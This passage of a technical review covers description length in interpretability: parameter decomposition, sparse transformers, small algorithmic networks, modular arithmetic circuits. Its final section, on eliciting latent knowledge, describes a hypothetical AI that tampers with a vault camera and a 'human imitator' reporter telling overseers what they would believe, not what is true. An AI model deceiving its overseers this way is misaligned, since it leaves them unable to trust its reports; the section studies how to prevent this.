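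Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from later in 2025, uses much smaller parts. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million weights, but each subcomponent of it needs only 3,840 numbers. SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a second network, which predicts the importance of each subcomponent on each input as a number g between 0 and 1. SPD tests these predictions by multiplying every subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and checking whether the output changes. A subcomponent with g = 1 has to stay as it is, while one with g = 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1.

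Random tests can miss the worst cases, because the effects of many random changes tend to cancel. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method that Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in April 2026, therefore adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging multipliers. It trains the decomposition to meet four requirements:

| Requirement | Condition on the parts | What the training loss penalises |
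|---|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | They add up to the network's weights | The size of any remainder |
| Minimality | Few of them are necessary on any one input | The total importance |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Every subset that includes the necessary parts gives the network's output | Changes in the output under random and worst-case multipliers |
| Simplicity | Each contains little computation | Importance on many inputs |

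A rank-one subcomponent can still be complicated. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a toy network in which eight separate circuits add up to a single rank-one matrix. The last penalty favors separating such circuits. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, a subcomponent that is important on 500 of them adds 500 × log₂ 501 ≈ 4,484 to the penalty, while two subcomponents that are important on 250 each add a total of 3,986. The logarithm also comes from description length. An error in a subcomponent affects every token on which the subcomponent is important, so one that is important more often needs more bits of precision.

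### One component per input

Mechanistic faithfulness is a strict requirement because it counts parts of a network as important even when their effects cancel out. Suppose two parts push the network's output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain why this strictness is needed by constructing a decomposition that is a lookup table of the data. For each input x in the data, they choose a component θₓ that gives the network's output on x when it is the only component present. They assign it an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. They then add one more component, with an importance of 0 everywhere, so that the components sum to the network's weights.

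A network with only two weights is enough to see how this works. Let its output be 2x₁ + 3x₂, so that its weights are (2, 3), and take three inputs:

| Input | Output | Made-up component |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 3 | (0, 3) |
| (1, 1) | 5 | (5, 0) |

The three components add up to (7, 3), so the extra component is (−5, 0). Each input needs only one component, which is the minimum, and each component is important for only one input, so the penalty for frequent use is also as low as possible. But we chose the components by looking at the outputs, and we learn nothing from them about how the network works. The table has no component for a new input such as (2, 1).

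The table fails if we can add back any combination of the unimportant components. On the input (1, 1), adding back (0, 3) gives the weights (5, 3) and an output of 8 instead of 5. Adding back half of it gives 6.5. Choosing different components doesn't help, because the component for (1, 1) would have to leave the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged. Both of its weights would then have to be zero, so it couldn't produce the output of 5.

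The components (2, 0) and (0, 3) do pass without any others. On the input (1, 0), any amount of (0, 3) leaves the output at 2. The input (1, 1) needs both components, so the average is 4/3 components per input, compared with 1 for the lookup table. This description is slightly longer, but it also gives the right answer for (2, 1).

The requirement also lets us combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the two sets together should give the right output on both. With the lookup table, combining the components for (1, 0) and (1, 1) gives the weights (7, 0), which output 7 on both inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues hope that researchers can build an account of the whole network by combining explanations of single inputs step by step.

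Ordinary MDL would exclude a large lookup table because every entry adds to the description length. VPD has no such penalty. When Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents in a later step, they leave out the dictionary's description length because the dictionary is described only once, so its share of the total becomes negligible with enough data. This holds for a dictionary of fixed size, but the lookup table gains a component with each new input. VPD therefore relies on the test with arbitrary combinations to exclude the lookup table.

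### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed 24 of its matrices, which contain about 28 million of those weights. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) were important for each token.

Keeping only the important subcomponents makes the model's predictions noticeably worse. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on new text (lower is better). The loss is 2.72 with all subcomponents and 2.94 with only the important ones. The original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the short description misses much of what the model learned later.

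Searching for damaging multipliers produces larger changes. The table gives the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

| Steps of the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8, if the divergence is measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). The search can change a subcomponent only to the extent that VPD marked it as unimportant, yet after 320 steps it has found changes that make the predictions far worse than random guessing.

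This does not necessarily mean the decomposition is wrong. Suppose 100 circuits are inactive on some input, but each still adds a small error of +0.01 or −0.01 to the output. Random errors typically cancel to about 0.1, but an optimiser that removes only the circuits with negative errors leaves a total of about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues still want to call these circuits unimportant, so they don't want complete robustness. When they test a decomposition, they make the search use the same multipliers across a batch of texts, which makes it harder to exploit the random errors on a single text.

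They expect that much more robustness is achievable, but do not know how much combining explanations requires. They suggest asking which changes someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model. A decomposition that fails only under other changes may be good enough for that person.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which replace a layer of neurons with a wider layer in which few units are active at a time. When they made the dictionary eight times as large, 57% of the transcoder's features and 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents had more than one match in the larger dictionary. VPD therefore seems less prone to the splitting that sparsity encourages in SAEs. However, repeated runs of VPD find rather different subcomponents, so researchers may still have to choose between decompositions.

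With the usual training objectives, VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final output, but those transcoders did much worse, often by a factor of 3 to 20, under a different test. For example, some that were trained on inputs containing earlier transcoders' errors failed on the original model's own activations. They had learned to compensate for each other's errors, so they could give good outputs without matching each layer's computation. VPD's results stayed about the same across the tests.

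### What VPD leaves out

VPD shortens the description of what the model uses on one token, but it does not compress the model. The 205 subcomponents for an average token contain between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, or 1% to 3% of the number of weights that VPD decomposed. The full set of 38,912 subcomponents contains about 121 million numbers, more than four times as many as those weights. Even the 9,972 in use contain between 15 and 38 million.

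Judging from its dimensions, the network that predicts the importance values has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. VPD's loss does not count these weights, although finding out which subcomponents matter for a new text takes either this network or many experiments. Listing 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents takes at most about 2,700 bits, but describing the rule that selects them takes far more.

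These descriptions also omit something more basic, the computation itself. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output. The two differ because parts of a network interact. Suppose two subcomponents contribute 3 and −2 to a hidden unit that replaces negative values with zero. Separately, they would make the unit output 3 and 0, but together they make it output 1. With 205 subcomponents there are 20,910 pairs, and a list of the subcomponents doesn't show which pairs interact or how.

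Bushnaq and colleagues traced some behaviours, such as how the model closes brackets, by drawing graphs of how strongly each subcomponent influences others. These graphs are incomplete explanations, because nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone. Preliminary results suggest that the interactions are simpler than the worst case. But there is no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and Bushnaq and colleagues have no reason to think that their penalties are the best substitutes for one.

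### The description length of an explanation

Gauderis and colleagues propose a measure that includes the interactions and the interpretation as well as the parts. They represent a model as a diagram of boxes and wires, in which each box computes some function and the wires show where its inputs come from. The compositional description length of an explanation is

L(wiring) + the sum of L(function) over all boxes + L(interpretation).

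The first two terms depend only on the model and how we divide it into boxes. The last is the length of the description that relates the boxes' functions to concepts a person understands. Someone with all three descriptions can reconstruct the explanation of the whole model, so their total length is an upper limit on the length of the shortest description of that explanation.

We can lower this limit by redrawing the diagram without changing what the model computes. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies animals and their colours, where the new diagram separates two tasks that were mixed together in the original. They call a redrawing a compressive refinement if it reduces the total of the first two terms. They regard SAEs and parameter decomposition as methods of this general kind, and note that most successful research so far has reduced these terms rather than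 the cost of interpretation.

A refinement can also make the parts harder to understand, so it is an improvement only if it saves more bits than it adds. Suppose it reduces the first two terms from 1,000 bits to 600. If the bits needed to interpret the parts rise from 100 to 300, the total falls from 1,100 to 900. If they rise to 600, the total is 1,200 and the original diagram was better. Gauderis and colleagues call this comparison the parsimony criterion.

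They prove that every compressive refinement meets the criterion if a model with a shorter description is never harder to interpret. The proof is short because this condition means that the interpretation term cannot rise when the other terms fall. The condition is strong. A code based on program length would violate it, because the shorter of the two Fibonacci programs takes longer to explain.

One could try to meet the condition by choosing a code that gives short descriptions to structure people find easy to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical structure. Some researchers instead train the network itself to be sparse. Gauderis and colleagues connect the choice of code to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned good explanations.

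The proof does not assume the conjecture is true. But nobody can check whether a particular code meets the condition for a particular network, because the effort of interpretation depends on the person and nobody has a way to measure it.

Dividing a model into smaller boxes also makes the wiring longer. Gauderis and colleagues expect this to remain manageable, because any efficiently computable function can be split into polynomially many small functions, each with a few inputs. But that can still be far too many boxes for a person to follow.

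Lowering the upper limit does not necessarily make the explanation of the model's overall behaviour simpler. If a refinement leaves the model's function exactly the same, and we interpret functions as before, the explanation of the whole model stays the same, and so does its shortest description. Only the description that goes through the parts gets shorter, though that may be what a person needs.

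Gauderis and colleagues also concede that their measure assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it a poor model of human readers. By this measure, the proof about the prime numbers is short even if a program would need a long time to find it. They suggest epiplexity as an alternative because it limits running time, but they leave applying it to explanations for future work.

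## Do networks that are simple to describe have short explanations?

Researchers apply SAEs and parameter decomposition to networks that have finished training. By then, training has picked one setting of the weights from the many that would fit the data. If training favours simple networks, and simple networks have short explanations, then training itself would make networks somewhat easier to understand. Several recent results support the claim that training favours simple networks, but they measure simplicity in different ways, and none measures the length of an explanation.

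### Weight decay and short programs

Most training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* connects this with program length. The weight norm in its main theorem is the sum of the sizes of the weights, each raised to some fixed power. In units set by the smallest nonzero weight that the network can store, the smallest norm of any network that computes a function f is approximately

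K(f) / log₂ K(f),

and the ratio of the two approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. At a fixed precision, the value of a weight takes only a few bits to specify. But a nonzero weight in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix could be in any of a million places, so its position takes about 20 bits. A network with a small norm has few nonzero weights, and a short program can list them and simulate the network. Conversely, we can store any program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights and use the rest of the network to run it.

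This theorem is about functions, because it considers only the smallest-norm network for each one. It requires weights of fixed precision and a looped transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly and gains one position of working memory each time. Such a network can run any program, whereas an ordinary transformer is limited by its fixed number of layers. For networks without loops, the paper cites a theorem by Jacot (2025) that relates the smallest norm to circuit size instead of program length.

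The formula also becomes accurate very slowly. For a program of 2^20 bits, it gives about 52,000 nonzero weights, while the construction in the proof uses about 387,000. The theorem also covers only the best possible network. Training would have to find that network, with a penalty on the norm that matches the complexity of the task. Drawing weights at random does not produce a preference for short programs either. If we draw the weights of larger and larger networks independently, either small norms almost never occur or almost none of the networks ever output anything.

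### Does training reach the shortest description?

Shaw and colleagues tested this with a code whose length gradient-based training can try to minimise. They proved a guarantee for this type of code similar to the one described in the first section. The code uses fewer bits to describe weights that cluster around a few values. The task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They started training both from random weights and from weights that a compiler produced from a short program for parity.

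| Starting weights | What training minimised | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on new lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Errors only | not calculated | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| From the compiler | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks got every training example right. Under this code, the compiled network takes less than a three-thousandth as many bits as either of the others, and it is the only one that works on inputs of new lengths. So the objective was fine, but the optimiser didn't find its minimum. Shaw and colleagues identified a likely cause in an even simpler test. The code's prior should develop several narrow peaks, one for each common value of the weights, but it collapsed into a single peak during training.

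In this experiment, training ended at a network with a very long description, even though a network with a very short one existed and the training objective favoured it. Parity is only one task, however, and it is known to be hard for transformers to learn.

### Counting the bits in trained weights

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) studies the weights themselves, using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings behave alike. In this theory, a trained network has a local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly the set of nearby weights with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed change in loss gets smaller.

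Suppose the loss rises by w² when we move one weight by w. To keep the rise below 0.0001, the weight has to stay within a range of width 0.02. If the loss rises by w⁴ instead, the range has width 0.2, so we need fewer digits to specify the weight. λ is ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second.

The paper proves that a two-part code exists whose extra length depends on λ when the dataset is large. In the standard theory, the main term of this extra length is λ log₂ n bits for n examples. If n is a million, that is about 10 bits in the first case and 5 in the second. A low λ therefore means that the weights tolerate imprecision, but we can't learn from it what they compute.

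Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) start from the training data instead in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They measure prequential regret, which is how many more bits it takes to encode the training labels while the network is still learning from them than to encode them with the final network. The estimate of epiplexity uses the same difference.

Their theorem states that, under one condition, the average regret is at least the average description length of the trained weights. But this length is measured in a code that gives short descriptions to weights the training algorithm often produces from the same inputs. A receiver who already has the inputs, the initial weights and the algorithm can rebuild the final weights from the labels alone, provided that training involves no further randomness. The CIFAR-10 dataset has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so its labels take at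 most about 166,000 bits. So under this code, the weights of any network trained on CIFAR-10 in this way take at most that many bits on average, even if the labels are random and the network has memorised them. Someone without the images and the algorithm would need 32 million bits to write down a million weights.

The condition is that the trained network gives the training labels at least as much probability as someone could give them by working backwards from the weights. Yang and colleagues cannot check this directly. It would fail if the weights revealed the labels exactly but the network was not quite certain of them. But it follows from their proof that adding the bits needed to encode the labels with the final network always restores the inequality. Few bits are needed when the network fits its training data almost perfectly, so a failure then matters little.

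They also measured the regret of 540 networks on CIFAR-10. Regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, while an earlier estimate of how much information the weights contain about the training data had a correlation of 0.08. Another 99 networks on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset showed a similar pattern. The exceptions were three networks that had barely learned the training data and had negative regret.

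The connection with generalisation depends on these correlations, because the paper's bounds on the test error don't exclude anything. The bounds include the length of a description of which examples are in the test set, and this length is too large. For example, there are six ways to split four examples into two for training and two for testing. If a network is wrong on exactly two of the four, the chance that both are in the test set is one in six. The bound excludes only outcomes with a chance below one in twelve, so it doesn't exclude the network being wrong on every test example. The same calculation works for datasets of any size.

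### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained networks to be simple more directly and then looked for explanations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number they kept, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron was then connected to only a few other parts of the network.

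They used 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything outside it fixed at its average value. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, which are the nonzero weights connecting its parts. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models that predicted Python equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

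The circuit for quotation marks has nine edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string ends, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens only 0.01, so this explanation predicts that the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction on a new type of input is better evidence for an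 explanation than a small circuit is.

However, Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit is also more complicated than its explanation. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components that the explanation leaves out add another 1,217.

The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and at a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

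Sparsity and description length are different things, so these results don't show that networks with short descriptions have short explanations. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and also made better predictions. But the larger model takes more bits to describe, because each nonzero weight could be in more places. Specifying which million weights are nonzero takes about 8.1 million bits in a model with 100 million weights, and about 11.4 million bits in a model with a billion. The explanations are more likely to be short because each neuron has few connections.

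*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, far more than in a dense model. An explanation of the network must still combine these interpretations, because one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

### Tiny networks without a full explanation

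A network can also have a short description because it is very small. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. One task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks for this task read the numbers one at a time and use the same weights at every step to update their hidden units. ARC studied three of these networks closely.

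| Length of list | Hidden units | Weights | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Complete |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Incomplete |

ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether an explanation of a network's accuracy is complete. The total surprise should be no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For the network with ten weights, assumptions about the signs and sizes of the weights contribute 14 bits of surprise, and assumptions about which of two coefficients is larger in four regions of the input space contribute 4 bits. In two other regions the coefficients agree to within about one part in 2^11, which adds 22 bits. The total is 40 bits, which is plausibly about the amount of optimisation that training needed.

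ARC also set the weights of this network by hand, using only 1 and −1. For inputs x₀ and x₁, the two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁), like those of the difference network in the first section. The outputs for the two positions are then x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the larger output is always at the position of the smaller number. Here the weights with the shorter description also have the shorter explanation, and they make no errors.

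Checking the regions one by one does not work for the network with 432 weights. Each of its 16 hidden units can be zero or positive at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2^160 combinations. Because the network reuses its weights, adding steps can multiply the number of cases without lengthening the description of its hidden units. An explanation that went through every case could take far more bits than the weights, which take 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, about as much as a page of text.

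ARC found a pattern in five of the hidden units. For example, one unit approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised the maximum. Others give the maximum with one number left out. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, so these values help identify the largest and second-largest numbers. Using this idea, ARC designed a network with 22 hidden units that gets 99% of lists right.

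This explains the hand-built network but not the trained one, which has only 16 hidden units. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to units in its own design. ARC also ignores the errors in its approximations. It cannot use the partial explanation to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy from the weights as efficiently as by running the network on random lists. ARC would consider a method that did this a major breakthrough, and has published the problem as a challenge. Readers have since described more of the network's behaviour but have not claimed to explain it fully.

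### Modular addition

We can compare the lengths of the function, the weights and the explanation in a network that does modular addition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how small transformers add two numbers and output the remainder after dividing the sum by 113.

The network represents each number as an angle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The first layer turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and the neurons combine these into

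cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The last layer gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

added up over a few frequencies. The score is highest when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the same steps under the name "trigonometric" algorithm. The network uses several frequencies because a single frequency separates the answers poorly. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.9985. Adding a second frequency, k = 40, raises the smallest gap between the correct answer and any other from 0.0015 to 0.089.

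Nanda and colleagues tested the account by analysing the weights and activations and by removing parts of the computation at particular frequencies. This evidence is empirical, and only the trigonometric identities in the account have been proved.

| What we write down | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| The function, as the Python program `lambda a,b:(a+b)%113` | 140 bits |
| The mechanism, as described above | 5,000 bits |
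| All 12,769 correct answers | 87,000 bits |
| The network's weights | 7.2 million bits |

The last figure assumes 32 bits per weight and about 226,000 weights, as in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and 128 numbers per token. The explanation is over 1,000 times shorter than the weights, but about 35 times longer than the program. Someone who knows the program can predict the network's answers but has no reason to expect the network to use cosines.

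The explanation is also slightly incomplete. It omits which frequencies the network uses, although naming five of the 56 possible ones would add only about 22 bits. It also covers what the neurons compute but not how, a gap that the later account of the neurons as an integral addresses. Neither addition is likely to make the explanation nearly as long as the weights.

The network's training history also suggests how weight decay can shorten an explanation. These networks show grokking, meaning they memorise their training examples first and generalise much later. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses about 3,830 of the pairs for training and the other 8,939 for testing. The answers to the training pairs alone take about 26,000 bits. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, the formation of the trigonometric circuit, and a cleanup in which the memorising parts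 disappear. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers badly hampers the general algorithm until the cleanup. Before the cleanup, a complete explanation would have to include the memorised answers as well as the cosines. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) trains its networks with strong weight decay, which penalises the norm of the weights and so favours removing those the network no longer needs. A simpler network and a shorter explanation seem to arrive together here, but that is an inference from one well-chosen task.

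Even for this task, networks that compute the same function can use different mechanisms. The same 2024 paper mentions earlier research that found networks without attention adding in ways that don't depend on the trigonometric identities. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) measures such differences in 30 recurrent networks that all reach 100% accuracy on their task. It defines a circuit's size as the smallest number of components that carry the relevant information, and tests whether components carry it by replacing their activations with those from another input. With a required success rate of 90%, ten of the networks need two components, 19 need three and one needs four. We therefore cannot use a theorem about the complexity of a function to predict how long the explanation of a particular network will be.

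### An explanation that took longer to find

Modular multiplication seemed much harder to explain than addition. Networks learn it just as well, but when researchers looked for the same cosines, they found the networks used all frequencies, not just a few. This suggested a different, less interpretable algorithm.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the complexity came from the way researchers had analysed the networks. We can write every nonzero remainder as a power of one suitable number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For remainders after division by 7, the number 3 works:

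| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To multiply 6 by 5, we add their exponents, 3 and 5, to get 8. The exponents repeat every 6, so an exponent of 8 is equivalent to an exponent of 2, which gives the answer 2. This is correct because 30 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. When the modulus is 113 instead of 7, the exponents repeat every 112.

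If we order the numbers by exponent instead of size, the network's first layer uses only a few frequencies, and its neurons fall into clear groups. The network multiplies by adding exponents, using an algorithm like the one for addition. Researchers made the explanation much shorter by finding a better language for it, without changing the network's weights.

The network with 432 weights might also have a short explanation in some language that nobody has tried. Or its remaining 11 hidden units, and its errors on about one list in 21, might have no explanation much shorter than the weights. ARC's failure to find an explanation doesn't rule out either possibility.

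## Would selecting models for short explanations favour truthful ones?

A network with a short explanation does not necessarily give truthful answers. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* proposes training on explanation length as a way of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and whether this would work depends on the details of that problem.

### A vault with two possible reporters

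*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains ELK with an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI controls the building's sensors and machinery. Its main component, a predictor, takes a video of the room and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. Such a sequence might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there.

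The predictor has to account for tampering to predict the video correctly, so it seems to have information that the people watching do not. To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal values and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on simple situations in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

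Training could produce a direct translator, which converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in the room, the translator can find the diamond and check whether it is on the pedestal. But training could also produce a human imitator, which Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator. The imitator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

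| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: an obvious theft | No | No | No |
| Later: a theft behind a well-faked video | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last situation. People can't label such cases correctly, so they can't use them to train the reporter.

### Why feedback does not settle the choice

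Both reporters fit the training answers perfectly if people make no mistakes in training, but if they do, the imitator fits better because it copies the mistakes. Suppose a faked video fools people on 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The translator then disagrees with 10 of the training answers, and encoding these disagreements takes about 81 bits in MDL's two-part code. The imitator therefore has the shorter total description unless its own description is at least that much longer than the translator's.

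Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest answers, which report what the model considers most probable. If a model gives the diamond a 70% chance of being on the pedestal, answering "yes" when asked whether it is there is honest, but untruthful if a thief has taken it. They show that in suitable environments, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable model with enough information are also truthful.

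Their theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If a training method has no preference among models that do as well as possible in training, it may produce a model that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one, because both do equally well. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this. It also assumes that people and the model describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the problem of translating between different concepts.

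The theorem does not apply to methods that prefer some of these models to others. Selecting reporters by length, speed or explanation is such a method, so it could in principle favour the translator.

### The shortest reporter and the fastest reporter

Preferring the shortest reporter works badly when the predictor is much more sophisticated than a person. The imitator has to contain a model of a person and a method for drawing conclusions from it, but its length doesn't depend on the predictor. The translator has to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones, and there is no obvious limit on the length of that conversion. Suppose the imitator is a billion bits long and the translator is 0.1% as long as the predictor. If the predictor is 100 billion bits long, the translator is 100 million bits long, which is shorter than the imitator. If the predictor is 10 trillion bits long, the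 translator is 10 billion bits long, ten times as long as the imitator.

Running time seems to lead to the same problem. Suppose the predictor divides the room into a grid with 1,000 points in each direction, and the translator checks all one billion points for the diamond. The translator is then faster than an imitator that takes five billion steps to reason like a person. But if the grid becomes twice as fine in each direction, the translator has to check eight billion points, and the imitator is faster.

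Even so, Christiano and colleagues found a penalty on computation more promising than the approaches they had considered earlier. No one can draw every possible conclusion from the evidence in a limited time, so the imitator may have to do a lot of work to match people's answers. The translator can use conclusions that the predictor has already reached. The length this saves cannot exceed the length of a model of a person, but the time it saves can grow with how much computation the imitator would use for reasoning.

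Whether this is enough depends on the training questions. If people can answer them with little thought, so can the imitator, and the translator has little advantage. If a question is too hard, for example because the answer depends on an encrypted message, both reporters may be unable to answer it. The training set would need questions for which using the predictor's conclusions is the most efficient way to improve the reporter's answers. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a training set exists, but they did not construct one.

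"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising each reporter for the computation needed to produce the internal values it reads. The predictor may work out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show, in which case the translator needs less of the predictor's computation than the imitator does. The counterexample is a skilled robber who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it may still be stolen. A reporter can reduce its penalty by answering "yes" as soon as it is certain either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, training may favour it, and the reporter will then miss the theft.

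Hubinger (2022) is more sceptical in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. The translator must gain more from its extra length than every other possible reporter, not only the imitator. A strong enough penalty on time favours a lookup table, so the prior must also penalise length. But then the prior can favour the imitator again if the translation is complicated enough. Hubinger had found many additions to a simplicity prior that help the translator, but none that worked without the penalty on length.

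Using circuit size avoids having to choose a balance between the two penalties, since the number of gates is also a kind of description length. Hubinger knew of no clear reason why the resulting balance would favour the translator, and no strong reason why it wouldn't.

### Explaining why a reporter works

Tao Lin's proposal would instead compare explanations of the model's behaviour, which for the reporters means explanations of why each one gives the right answers. A commenter under *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* argued that this would favour the translator, though they called their own argument "short and bad". The translator works because it takes the model's concept of some fact X and outputs it. Any other working reporter takes the same concept and then does something else with it, so the explanation of its success is longer because it has to include the extra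 steps too.

In the vault example, the translator answers "yes" because the predictor represents the diamond as being on the pedestal. The imitator answers "yes" because the predictor represents the diamond as being there and therefore predicts a video that shows it, and a person who watched that video would believe the diamond was there. The second explanation contains the first and adds two steps. By this argument, the translator has the shorter explanation even if the translator itself is longer or slower.

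A reply in the thread objects that some bad reporters never have to use the concept. The imitator uses X only if X helps to model people, and for many facts it doesn't. Suppose the question is whether the diamond is genuine, and people answer "yes" whenever they see a certificate beside it. The imitator only has to look for the certificate. If all the certificates in training are accurate, it answers correctly without using the predictor's information about the stone.

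This example also shows that the result depends on which behaviour we explain. We have to mention the stone to explain why the imitator's answers are true, because the certificates are accurate only if the stones are genuine. But we can explain why its answers match the training answers just by saying that people looked at the certificate too. Training measures this match, and people provided the training answers, so the shortest explanation may well be that the reporter reasons as they do, in which case the rule favours the imitator.

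Another difficulty is that the translator depends on many details of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that has to test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. Its answers would be nonsense if these variables represented something else. The imitator needs only the actions and the parts of the predictor that represent the videos, so it works with many different predictors. Christiano and colleagues hoped to select against the imitator by penalising reporters that work with many predictors. But an imitator could avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and answering nonsense if it finds a different one.

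If we select models for short explanations, the same difference could count against the translator. A complete explanation of its success has to include why each variable it reads represents the right thing. In a predictor with a million variables, it takes about 40 bits just to specify which two variables to compare, and a translator for many concepts would need many more. The commenter's argument assumes that both explanations can refer to the model's concept without getting longer.

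| Selection rule | The translator does well if | The imitator does well if |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest reporter | The predictor's concepts are easy to convert into human ones | The conversion is longer than a model of a person |
| Fastest reporter | Reasoning like a person takes longer than using the predictor's conclusions | The training questions are easy for people, or the conversion is slow |
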